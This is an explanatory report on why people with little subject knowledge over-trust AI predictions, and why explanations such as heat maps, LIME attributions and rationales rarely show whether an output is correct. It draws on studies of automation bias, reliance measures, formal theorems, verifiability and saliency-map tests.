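# Why novices over-trust AI predictions, and why explanations of an output do not show whether it is reliable

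## What over-trust is and how it is measured

People who know little about a subject tend to accept an AI system's predictions about it whether the predictions are right or wrong. Researchers call this over-trust. They first studied it in aviation, among people working with automated aids, and it now arises wherever lay people ask AI systems for diagnoses or forecasts. The explanations shown beside predictions, which many designers hoped would fix over-trust, mostly describe or justify one answer and don't show how often the system gets answers of that kind right.

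Suppose a man photographs a dark mole on his arm and asks an AI system whether it is cancerous. The system answers "probably malignant" and adds a few fluent sentences about the ragged edge and uneven colour. He looks at his arm and sees that the edge is ragged. But he has never compared moles with their biopsy results, so he cannot tell whether an edge like that usually means cancer, and the answer does not include how often the system is wrong about moles like his. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics about an experiment on skin diagnosis, describes how a patient can arrive at the clinic already convinced of a false diagnosis. The doctor then has to find the real diagnosis and also talk the patient out of the false one.

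### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, though everyday speech calls both "trust". Trust is a user's belief that the system will be right, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating. Reliance is whether the user follows the output. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to research on older machines. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with intentions and circumstances affecting whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust (Raees and Papangelis, 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*). Lee and See give examples of people relying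 on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

The experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of trust and willingness to rely on the AI with how often they then followed its advice. The correlation was .425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A survey in which novices say they trust AI is therefore weak evidence of what they will do with a particular answer.

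Lee and See also describe two ways trust can fit a system, calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the system's real capability. Strictly speaking, over-trust is trust that exceeds that capability. Resolution is how finely trust varies as capability varies. Someone who puts 80% trust in every answer from a system that is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated overall but has no resolution, because they trust right and wrong answers equally. The behavioural counterpart of resolution is discrimination, which is how well a user tells the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones. Researchers measure it by comparing how often the user accepts each kind.

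### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own checking. The idea comes from aviation research of the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots in computerised cockpits, described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contradictory information.

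*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows both. Eighty students worked through eight simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Some also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, and they knew that the aid could fail but the gauges and map never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

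The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it, because the aid was right at most events. Their over-reliance therefore does not show up in the total score, or in their opinion of the aid. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. By that measure they trusted the aid too little, even though they followed most of its errors.

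A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), treats automation bias and complacency (slack monitoring of a machine that usually works) as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. That account fits a student with a reliable gauge in front of him better than it fits the man with the mole, who has no gauge. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports an earlier finding that undue trust grows as the automation becomes harder to check, and for a novice, checking may mean learning the subject first. Someone may therefore accept a wrong answer because he did not check it or because he could not, and a reminder to check would presumably help only in the first case.

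### Four things called expertise

This report uses "novice" to mean someone who knows little about the subject of the prediction, however much they know about AI. Studies use "expertise" more loosely, to mean at least four different things, and a person can have some of them without the others.

A dermatologist examining a mole has knowledge of the subject that the patient lacks. Researchers usually infer this knowledge from a qualification or years of practice. Unaided skill is how often a person gets the task right without AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets of people deciding with AI advice and, where the data allowed, sorted people into thirds by unaided skill. People can know a subject well and still be very poor at a task that involves it. In one of the datasets, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fabricated. Most adults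 know what a hotel stay is like, but the participants got only 51% right, about the same as random guessing.

The third factor is self-rated skill. Romeo and Conti list confidence in one's own decision separately from experience because confident people rely less on outside support, and that confidence may not be justified. The fourth factor is familiarity with AI. An engineer who builds image classifiers knows a lot about how they fail but may know nothing about diagnosing moles.

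Much of the evidence concerns only novices. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices, and they grouped people who know the subject and people who know AI into a single category. Without a comparison group, an experiment that finds novices over-relying on AI cannot show that specialists would have done better.

### What a user may see beside the answer

The bare minimum is a prediction with a confidence score, such as "malignant, 85%". MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* lists this among the displays for skin images, along with three kinds of explanation. The main kinds that appear in research and in products are these:

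- Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input influenced the output. On a photograph it takes the form of a heat map, with the influential region of the mole in red.
- Similar cases are past examples that resemble the new one, say three moles that turned out to be malignant.
- An after-the-fact rationale is a text written after the answer to justify it, like the sentences about the ragged edge.
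- A reasoning trace is the text a language model produces before its answer, which the user sees in full or as a summary.

Heat maps, similar cases, rationales and reasoning traces are all output-focused explanations. They explain a single output through influential inputs, comparable examples or an argument, but they do not show how often the model is right in such cases. A display of similar cases could show this if it included the model's own record on them. A confidence score indicates the chance of error only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 85 of every 100 moles the system labels "malignant, 85%" are malignant.

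*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argued that explaining a single output can tell people whether to believe it. The paper introduced LIME, a widely used method of feature attribution. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for instance a text with some words removed, and records how the model's prediction changes. It then fits a short list of weighted features that approximates the model's behaviour on similar inputs. The first use the paper named for LIME was "deciding if one should trust a prediction".

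Ribeiro and colleagues' leading example is a model that predicts flu. LIME shows that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it, and a doctor can use this list to make an informed decision about whether to trust the model. That decision depends on the doctor's medical knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues note that people usually have prior knowledge of the domain, which they can use to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasons behind it. A patient reading the same list does not know how much a lack of fatigue should count.

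Ordinary knowledge is sometimes enough to see from an explanation that a model is faulty. In another of the paper's examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. The paper also argues in favour of explanations by noting that they can increase people's acceptance of film recommendations. This benefit differs from the one in the flu example, because acceptance can rise for good and bad recommendations alike.

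### Why agreement and accuracy mislead

Researchers need a way to measure over-trust to find out whether explanations, or anything else, reduce it. The two obvious measures, how often people agree with the AI and how many decisions they get right, can both hide over-trust. In a made-up example, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who rejects one of its 20 wrong answers gets that question right, because there are only two possible answers.

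| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted (of 80) | 76 (95%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong AI answers accepted (of 20) | 18 (90%) | 6 (30%) |
| Total agreement with the AI | 94 | 74 |
| Correct final decisions | 78 | 82 |

The totals of 78 and 82 are close, but the expert accepts right answers 55 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while the novice does so only 5 points more often. Agreement is no better as a measure, because it shows that the novice accepts the AI's answers more often but not whether the extra answers accepted were right or wrong.

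Users can over-trust this AI and still score well on accuracy because it is usually right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected accuracy of a user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. If such a user accepts a share *A* of this AI's answers, the expected number of correct decisions is 80*A* + 20(1 − *A*), or 20 + 60*A*, so the score rises with the acceptance rate. At the novice's acceptance rate of 94%, the formula gives 76.4, so the novice's actual score of 78 is barely better than chance. At the expert's rate of 74%, it gives 64.4, well below the expert's actual score of 82.

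Any display change that only makes people accept more of the AI's advice will therefore raise their accuracy, provided the AI beats chance. Scores for "appropriate reliance" can have the same defect. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature defines the term poorly, and that one common definition is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. In a yes-or-no task, counting those cases gives the number of correct decisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised such a score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. It cautions that this does not show people became better at telling right advice from wrong, because the effect on acceptance did not measurably differ between the two.

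Signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well an observer picks out a signal from noise, separately measures how well a user tells right AI answers from wrong ones and how inclined they are to accept answers in general. Let *H* be the share of right AI answers that a user accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones, and let *z* convert a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). The general inclination to accept is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which is negative for people who lean towards accepting. The novice has a *d′* of about 0.36 and a *c* of −1.46, while the expert has a *d′* of about 1.56 and a *c* of −0.26. Berger and colleagues use these two measures to distinguish people who take too little advice from people who cannot tell which advice to take.

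Without that separation, the same data can support opposite diagnoses. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found this problem in published experiments. The novice would have scored 80 by accepting everything, which looks like under-reliance. But 18 of the novice's 22 wrong decisions came from following the AI, which looks like over-reliance. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the person with an ideal user who follows the AI equally often but picks the best occasions to do so. The gap in performance between the person and that ideal user is the loss from poor discrimination, and any remaining loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom.

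Accepting an AI's answer does not always mean relying on it. The expert may have reached most of those 68 right answers before looking at the screen. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes every case in which the person's first answer already matches the AI's, and Guo and colleagues likewise define reliance only where the two disagree. Measuring reliance this way requires an experiment in which participants give an answer, see the AI's, and then answer again. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this design. Schoeffer and colleagues point out two drawbacks. People may cling to a first answer once they have given it, and many real decisions, such as that of the man with the mole, do not involve writing one down.

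People look less credulous than the word "over-trust" suggests when trust is measured on cases where they and the AI disagree. Across the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, which include both lay people and specialists, people were more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right than to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong. They switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one only 34% of the time, and kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one 80% of the time.

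A high rate of reliance among novices does not by itself prove over-trust, because weak performers do better when they follow a good model more often. In the hotel-review task, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. A participant who accepted every verdict would have gained 36 percentage points in accuracy without catching any of the AI's errors. Berger and colleagues calculate that more acceptance would have helped in this task even though participants were poor at telling the AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

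Whether people accept too many AI predictions also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking AI output as a detection task. It bases the best threshold for stepping in on the odds that a statement is true and on the harm of a missed error relative to that of a needless correction. It describes over-reliance as a threshold "too lenient for the stakes". A rate of acceptance that makes sense for hotel reviews can be reckless for moles, because accepting a false "harmless" about a melanoma can be fatal, while an unnecessary appointment takes an afternoon.

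## Theory: why an explanation of an output does not say whether it is right

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, conclude from a formal analysis that an explanation computed from a model can teach people about the model, but can help them see where the model is wrong only if they already know something about the subject. This is why a doctor can use LIME's list of flu symptoms to judge a prediction, while a patient mostly cannot.

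### The model, the truth and the reader's knowledge

The argument uses five terms, which the table applies to the man with the mole.

| Term | Meaning | In the mole example |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | The true rule, which gives the correct answer for every input | What a biopsy would find |
| *g* | The model, which gives a prediction for every input | The system's "malignant" or "harmless" |
| *z* | The error indicator, which is 1 where *f* and *g* differ and 0 where they agree | Whether the system is wrong about this mole |
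| *e*(*g*) | An explanation computed from the model | The heat map over the photograph |
| *H* | The person's knowledge and intuitions about the task | What the man knows about moles and cancer |

*H* includes only what is relevant to the task, so it excludes the ability to tell red from blue on a heat map. *H* can also be wrong.

The man has his own idea of what the mole is (*f*), what the system will predict (*g*) and whether the system is wrong (*z*). An explanation improves his understanding if it brings one of those ideas closer to the truth. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people, and every measure of understanding they found concerned *f*, *g* or *z*.

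Suppose first that the system shows him a heat map but hides its prediction. LIME derives such a map from *g*'s responses, so the map can help him guess what *g* will output. After seeing enough maps, he may learn that the system classifies moles with ragged edges as malignant. The paper's first theorem is that an explanation derived from *g* can improve a person's understanding of *g*.

Now suppose the system also shows its prediction, as real products do. He no longer has to guess the output for this mole, but he wants to know *z*, which requires comparing *g* with *f*. The map cannot help him compare them, because no biopsy result went into making it. The same red edge would appear whether the system had learned a real sign of cancer or a false one. According to the second theorem, once he has seen the prediction, an explanation derived only from *g* cannot improve his understanding of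 *f* or *z* any further.

*H* lets a person use an explanation to judge whether an output is right. A dermatologist who sees the red edge knows roughly how often ragged edges turn out to be cancer, so she can raise or lower her estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong. In a yes-or-no task, this also improves her estimate of *f*, because if "malignant" is wrong, the mole is harmless.

As an extreme case, Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. The alien can learn from a highlight on the word "basketball" that the model links this string of characters with the sports category, but not whether the article is about sport.

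The second theorem assumes that the model's prediction already makes the best use of what the model learned from correct answers during training. A language model can break this assumption by writing a rationale that contradicts its own answer, and a reader may notice the contradiction without knowing the subject. Some evidence that this matters comes from a large experiment summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Explanations alone raised reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but over-reliance was lower when the incorrect explanations contained inconsistencies.

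Knowledge of the subject does not guarantee a better judgement either. A person can use it to judge whether the model relied on a relevant feature, and whether that feature supports the prediction. One model for detecting fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The word was a real clue in that dataset, because crowdworkers had written the fakes about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Most people would dismiss the word as irrelevant, and a reader who trusted that intuition would have rejected correct predictions.

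### What happened when people lost their knowledge of the task

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that let them take *H* away. They recruited 242 people online to guess whether someone earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles, each with an AI prediction and an explanation that named the feature behind the prediction. The profiles showed 136 participants a person's age and education, while the other 106 saw the same profiles as numbers labelled "feature A" and "feature B", which left them almost nothing to reason with.

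People who could not use their knowledge agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who could. This fits the theory, in which a person who knows nothing about the task does best by following the AI's prediction.

The experiment measured agreement with the AI, which does not show that the first group over-relied on it. The researchers made up the predictions to fit or contradict common intuitions, so there were no right or wrong answers. Half the predictions went against the idea that educated people earn more, and much of the gap in agreement presumably comes from informed participants rejecting those. The two groups also read different instructions. The group with unlabelled features read that a neural network had built features A and B, which may have made the AI seem harder to question.

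Seventy of the informed participants believed, as the researchers had expected, that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. When the prediction followed the person's education, they agreed with it 90.71% of the time if the explanation named education and 83.57% of the time if it named age. When the prediction went against the person's education, agreement fell to 25% or less. Their agreement depended slightly on the explanation and much more on their own view of the prediction.

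### The ideal reasoner

Theorem 2 concerns people who know too little. A result from decision theory reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite end, about a reasoner who knows everything there is to know about how the system behaves. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They let *X* be the input, *Ŷ* the prediction and *Z* an explanation computed from the two. *R* is the average score of someone who makes the best possible decision with the information in the subscript. Their Proposition 1 is:

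*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

An ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation.

The proof uses the idea of a garbling. A garbling of some information is anything a person could make from it without learning more about the world, such as a blurred photocopy of a page or a summary of a book. David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that nobody can do better, on average, with a garbling than with the original. An explanation is a garbling of the input and the prediction, because anyone with both and enough computing power could produce it. So adding the explanation to them cannot raise the best attainable score, and it cannot lower that score because the reasoner can ignore the explanation.

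This reasoner is unusual because he knows the full joint distribution, meaning how often each true answer goes with each combination of input and prediction. From a photograph of a mole, he knows what fraction of such moles are cancerous. The same proof implies that if he has everything the model had as input, the model's *prediction* adds nothing for him either. But a patient who cannot tell whether a mole is cancerous can learn something from a system that usually can, so the proof does not show that predictions or explanations are useless to real users.

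Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude, more cautiously, that anyone who offers an explanation is assuming that users fall short of the ideal, and should work out how. Some users take in the information in the input imperfectly. For example, a trainee radiologist has the whole X-ray in front of her but cannot pick out the shadow that matters, and a heat map may make it easier to find. Other users may read the evidence correctly but choose badly, for example because they are in a hurry. An explanation can help them estimate whether the prediction is right by letting them compare it with their own reasoning.

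Both of these people already know something about how inputs relate to the truth. Guo, Ustun and Hullman also consider an agent who knows nothing about this relationship or how often the predictions are right. Such an agent has no grounds for judging the prediction or the explanation, so an explanation would help only if it directly included information about the truth, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. The man with the mole is close to this case.

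The paper's reanalysis of an earlier hotel-review experiment shows how hard it is to tell from accuracy alone whether explanations helped people judge the reviews themselves or led them to accept more of the AI's verdicts. Without explanations, participants made only about a fifth of the improvement over guessing that an ideal reader of the text could have made, so an explanation could have shown them much that they missed. Heat maps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights cannot help anyone find the informative words, so some of the gain probably came from people accepting more verdicts from an AI much better at the task than they were.

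### What can tell a novice about errors

Showing a model's track record would not help the ideal reasoner, who already knows it, but it can be the most useful information on the screen for a novice. Neither theorem rules this out, because a track record comes from comparing *g* with *f* on past cases and so contains information that no explanation derived from *g* alone can have. Chen and colleagues suggest including such information in explanations. For example, a highlight on "Chicago" could come with a note that the model is right 90% of the time when that word is important to its prediction.

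Calibrated confidence works for the same reason, because calibrating a score means checking it against the truth. But it helps a novice tell good answers from bad only if the two get different scores. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) took the answers in which language models were least confident and rewrote them to sound uncertain. This did little to help raters spot errors, because the models' confidence often did not indicate which answers were wrong.

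Outside sources can help too. A biopsy or a second opinion from a dermatologist does not come from the photograph and the prediction alone, so even the ideal reasoner might learn from it. A citation is useful to a novice if he can open it and find the answer there, but if he doesn't open it, it only makes the answer look better supported.

### How far a convincing explanation should move belief

The two theorems describe extremes, but most people know a little about most subjects. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, shows how much they can learn from an explanation. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a novice and an expert each judge whether its explanations are convincing. The figures in the first two rows of the table are invented.

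| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the explanation convincing when the AI is right | 90% | 90% |
| Finds the explanation convincing when the AI is wrong | 85% | 30% |
| Chance that the AI is right, given a convincing explanation | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Chance that the AI is right, given an unconvincing one | 0.73 | 0.36 |

For the novice with a convincing explanation, the calculation is

(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.72 / 0.89 ≈ 0.81.

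The novice started at 0.80, so the explanation has barely changed his confidence. Explanations convince him 90% of the time when the AI is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong, and how much he should update depends on the ratio of these two rates. For the expert, the rates are 90% and 30%. The two people differ only in how often they are convinced when the AI is wrong.

The explanation also changes what the expert should do. If the task is a yes-or-no question and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should accept an answer that has a 0.92 probability of being right and reject one that has a 0.36 probability. Over 100 questions, she would make 86 correct decisions, six more than if she accepted every answer. The novice should accept answers at both 0.81 and 0.73, so the explanation should never change his decision. If he rejected the answers that failed to convince him, he would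 reject three wrong answers and eight right ones, and make 75 correct decisions.

The system's track record would help him far more than an explanation. If he knew that the system is right only 60% of the time on moles like his, a convincing explanation would raise his confidence in its prediction to only about 61%.

In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants reported using the AI's explanation in 55.5% of the cases where the AI was right and 48.1% of those where it was wrong, which is closer to the novice's column than the expert's. If an AI is right 80% of the time, these rates mean that its answer has only an 82% chance of being right when a participant reports using the explanation. The comparison is rough because using an explanation is not quite the same as being convinced by it.

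The theory so far shows why explanations fail to help a novice, but not why he over-trusts predictions. A novice who understood his position would treat a convincing explanation as almost no evidence and leave his estimate at 0.81. Explanations harm him only if he misjudges how much evidence they provide. If he reads a fluent explanation as the expert would, he raises his estimate to 0.92, which is 11 points too high.

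Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found that people also misjudged what they could learn from explanations. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each participant studied three kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each, but rarely noticed when a question could not be answered from the explanation. One display used curves to show how the score would change if a single feature changed. All nine participants used the shapes of the curves to judge which feature had mattered most to the current score, although the curves do not show this. Putting the three explanations side by side did not reliably correct participants' mistakes, and some took apparent agreement between two displays as confirmation that they were right.

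The interviewers asked how the model worked and what an applicant could change, but not whether the prediction was right. That people fill in missing information about reliability in the same way is therefore a natural inference, not a finding. The problem may be partly fixable. In a follow-up study with 316 people, participants became better at recognising unsupported conclusions when a chatbot pointed out what an explanation could not show and then supplied an explanation that did show it.

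People can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model people who treat an AI's advice as independent of their own evidence when both draw on the same facts. Suppose the man thinks his mole is as likely to be malignant as not, and that a ragged edge triples the odds. Seeing the edge should raise his estimate to 75%. If the AI based its verdict entirely on that edge and he counts the verdict as new evidence of equal strength, he ends up at 90%. Amin and colleagues prove that an informative AI signal can worsen the decisions of people who reason this way, but never those of an ideal reasoner. Their model covers advice, not explanations, but an explanation that points him to the ragged edge seems likely to encourage the same error, because he finds the edge and feels that he has checked the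 verdict.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that the field has been asking the wrong thing of explanations, which help with a decision only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. On this view, whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning faithfully hardly matters for a single decision. An unfaithful explanation is good enough if it lets people check the answer, whereas a printout of a large model's weights is faithful but doesn't help them check it.

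Fok and Weld use the example of an AI that reports that a maze has a way through and draws the path. Finding a path is slow, but anyone who knows what a wall is can quickly check one by following it with a finger. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which nobody knows a fast general way to find solutions but a computer can quickly check a proposed one. A passage from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace also lets a reader check an AI's answer. Highlighted words in a film review do not show whether the AI has judged the review correctly, because a review can praise the special effects at length and still conclude that the film was terrible.

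Small changes to the task can remove the benefit. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a path to the recommended exit doesn't show whether another is nearer, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. Similarly, a rationale for "malignant" lists the signs that favour cancer, but the man would also need to know how often harmless moles have them. For some predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can verify the answer when the decision is due, because it depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

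Highlights and reasons can still expose a mistake, for example by showing that a lung cancer model relied on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld argue that this seldom helps, because a model often reaches a wrong answer for a plausible reason and the reader sees nothing wrong. A model can also reach a right answer for a bad reason. A reader who spots the flaw may then reject a correct prediction, or at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

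Their evidence is 29 results from earlier studies, each checked for whether people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 cases, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and people with the AI did not outperform both. In all five cases where the explanation did allow verification, including the maze experiments, people with the AI outperformed both. In the other three, they did so without verifiable explanations, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

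The match may be closer than it should be, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were in. There were also only five successes. Beating the AI alone is a demanding test, and an explanation could fail it but still help people catch some errors.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations improve decisions only by helping people verify an answer. Telling people that a model performs badly overall doesn't verify any particular answer, but it can improve their decisions by prompting them to rely on their own knowledge. This objection seems right, and it applies to every kind of track record. Fok and Weld can still make a narrower claim about explanations of single outputs, since the most obvious way for these to improve a decision is to help people check the answer.

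The same explanation can also be easy for one person to check and impossible for another. Fok and Weld accept that verification takes knowledge of the task, which reintroduces *H*. Anyone can check a path through a maze, but only because everyone already knows the rules. Effort also matters. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a cost-benefit account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people skip checking when the effort outweighs the risk of accepting a wrong answer. On this account, even a conscientious patient might not try to check a rationale about his mole.

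An argument can also look checkable without helping people judge the answer. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. With so few students, the drop may be due to chance, but there was no sign of a gain, even though worked mathematics should be relatively easy to check.

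For their larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters, whose judgements agreed moderately well with the students'. The raters scored justifications from seven models, with equal weight on right and wrong answers. The most accurate models tended to produce the least helpful justifications, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes fall on hard questions. But training a single model on people's preferences had a similar effect on grade-school arithmetic. Of the wrong answers that raters had missed without seeing the working, they caught 72% with it before the training and 60% after.

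Rewriting the justifications in simpler or more structured language did not reliably help, but adding new information did. For mathematics, the researchers compared each answer with other attempts at the same problem and marked where the attempts differed. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and flag the doubtful ones. The gains were modest, between 2 and 9 points on a 100-point scale.

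## Tests of explanation methods without users

An explanation may misdescribe the model, for instance by highlighting a patch of skin that had no influence on the prediction. It may also accurately describe a model that is wrong, and still look convincing. Researchers can look for both failures without recruiting users, by altering a model or its input to see whether the explanation changes, or by comparing the explanations of right and wrong outputs. These tests can rule out a method whose explanations are unrelated to the model, but they cannot show whether a person would notice a flaw in an explanation or be persuaded by the explanation anyway.

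### How heat maps work

A neural network that classifies images turns the pixels into a score for each label. The simplest heat map shows the gradient of one score, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a model with two inputs calculated its score as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient would be the two weights. In a large network, software works backwards through the layers to find the slope for each pixel, then colours the pixels where it is steepest.

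Plain gradient maps tend to be noisy, so researchers devised variants. SmoothGrad makes several copies of the image, adds random noise to each and averages their maps. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, often all black, gradually changes it into the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers.

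Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. Near the end of many networks, the image has become a small grid with many channels, each responding to a different pattern. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its effect on the label's score, adds up the channels in every square, drops negative totals and stretches the grid over the picture. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained networks to read chest X-rays for *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, and one of them has a grid of only 10 by 10 squares. In a network of this type, the totals, including the negative ones, add up to a fixed multiple of the score, apart from a constant. The map shows where in the picture the evidence for the score lies, but it does not provide an independent check on the score.

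### Maps that barely depend on the model

A heat map that shows what a model has learned should change if that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Those networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images, because the labels were unrelated to the images.

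Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a hybrid of it with Grad-CAM, stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. When the calculation distinguished pixels that counted for the label from those that counted against it, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible after several more layers were randomised, so a viewer could easily have missed the change. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures very similar to the maps that failed.

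*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed how much a failure proves, finding that the result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed the test too when each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

A heat map that passes such a test depends on the model, but it can still be useless for judging whether a label is correct. In a well-known example from Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" in a photograph of a husky looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute".

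### Heat maps of right and wrong findings

Rudin's example is a single picture, but Chapagai and colleagues have since compared maps for right and wrong outputs on a large scale. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested both there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia. Between 47% and 66% of the positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

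Both networks' maps passed the weight-randomisation test. The researchers measured how plausible a map was by dividing the share of its heat that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied, so evenly spread heat scores 1. The convolutional network's maps had a median score between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether the findings were right or wrong.

The table shows how well this score and the network's own confidence separated right findings from wrong ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right finding scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

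| Convolutional network | Plausibility of the heat map | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Plausibility scored between 0.522 and 0.536 for the transformer. Confidence was a modest guide, but better than the maps everywhere. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half would have cut this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps would have cut it to 50.3%. At the NIH, keeping the findings with the most plausible maps was slightly worse than keeping all the findings.

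Chapagai and colleagues point out that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a true alarm. This is the second kind of failure, in which the map may describe the model accurately even though the model is mistaken.

The plausibility score is crude. Heat on the wrong part of a lung counts as plausible, so a radiologist might reject a map that passes. On Stanford X-rays where specialists had outlined the abnormality, the hottest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for a point radiologists chose. But the study had no human readers, so it cannot show whether radiologists would use such misses to catch errors. A patient may be able to judge little except whether the heat is over the lungs, and in the maps of wrong findings it usually was.

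### Finding a fault nobody suspects

Attribution has exposed real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that the newsgroup classifier relied on words like "Posting" and that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, but a misleading cue is harder to spot when the viewer does not know to look for it.

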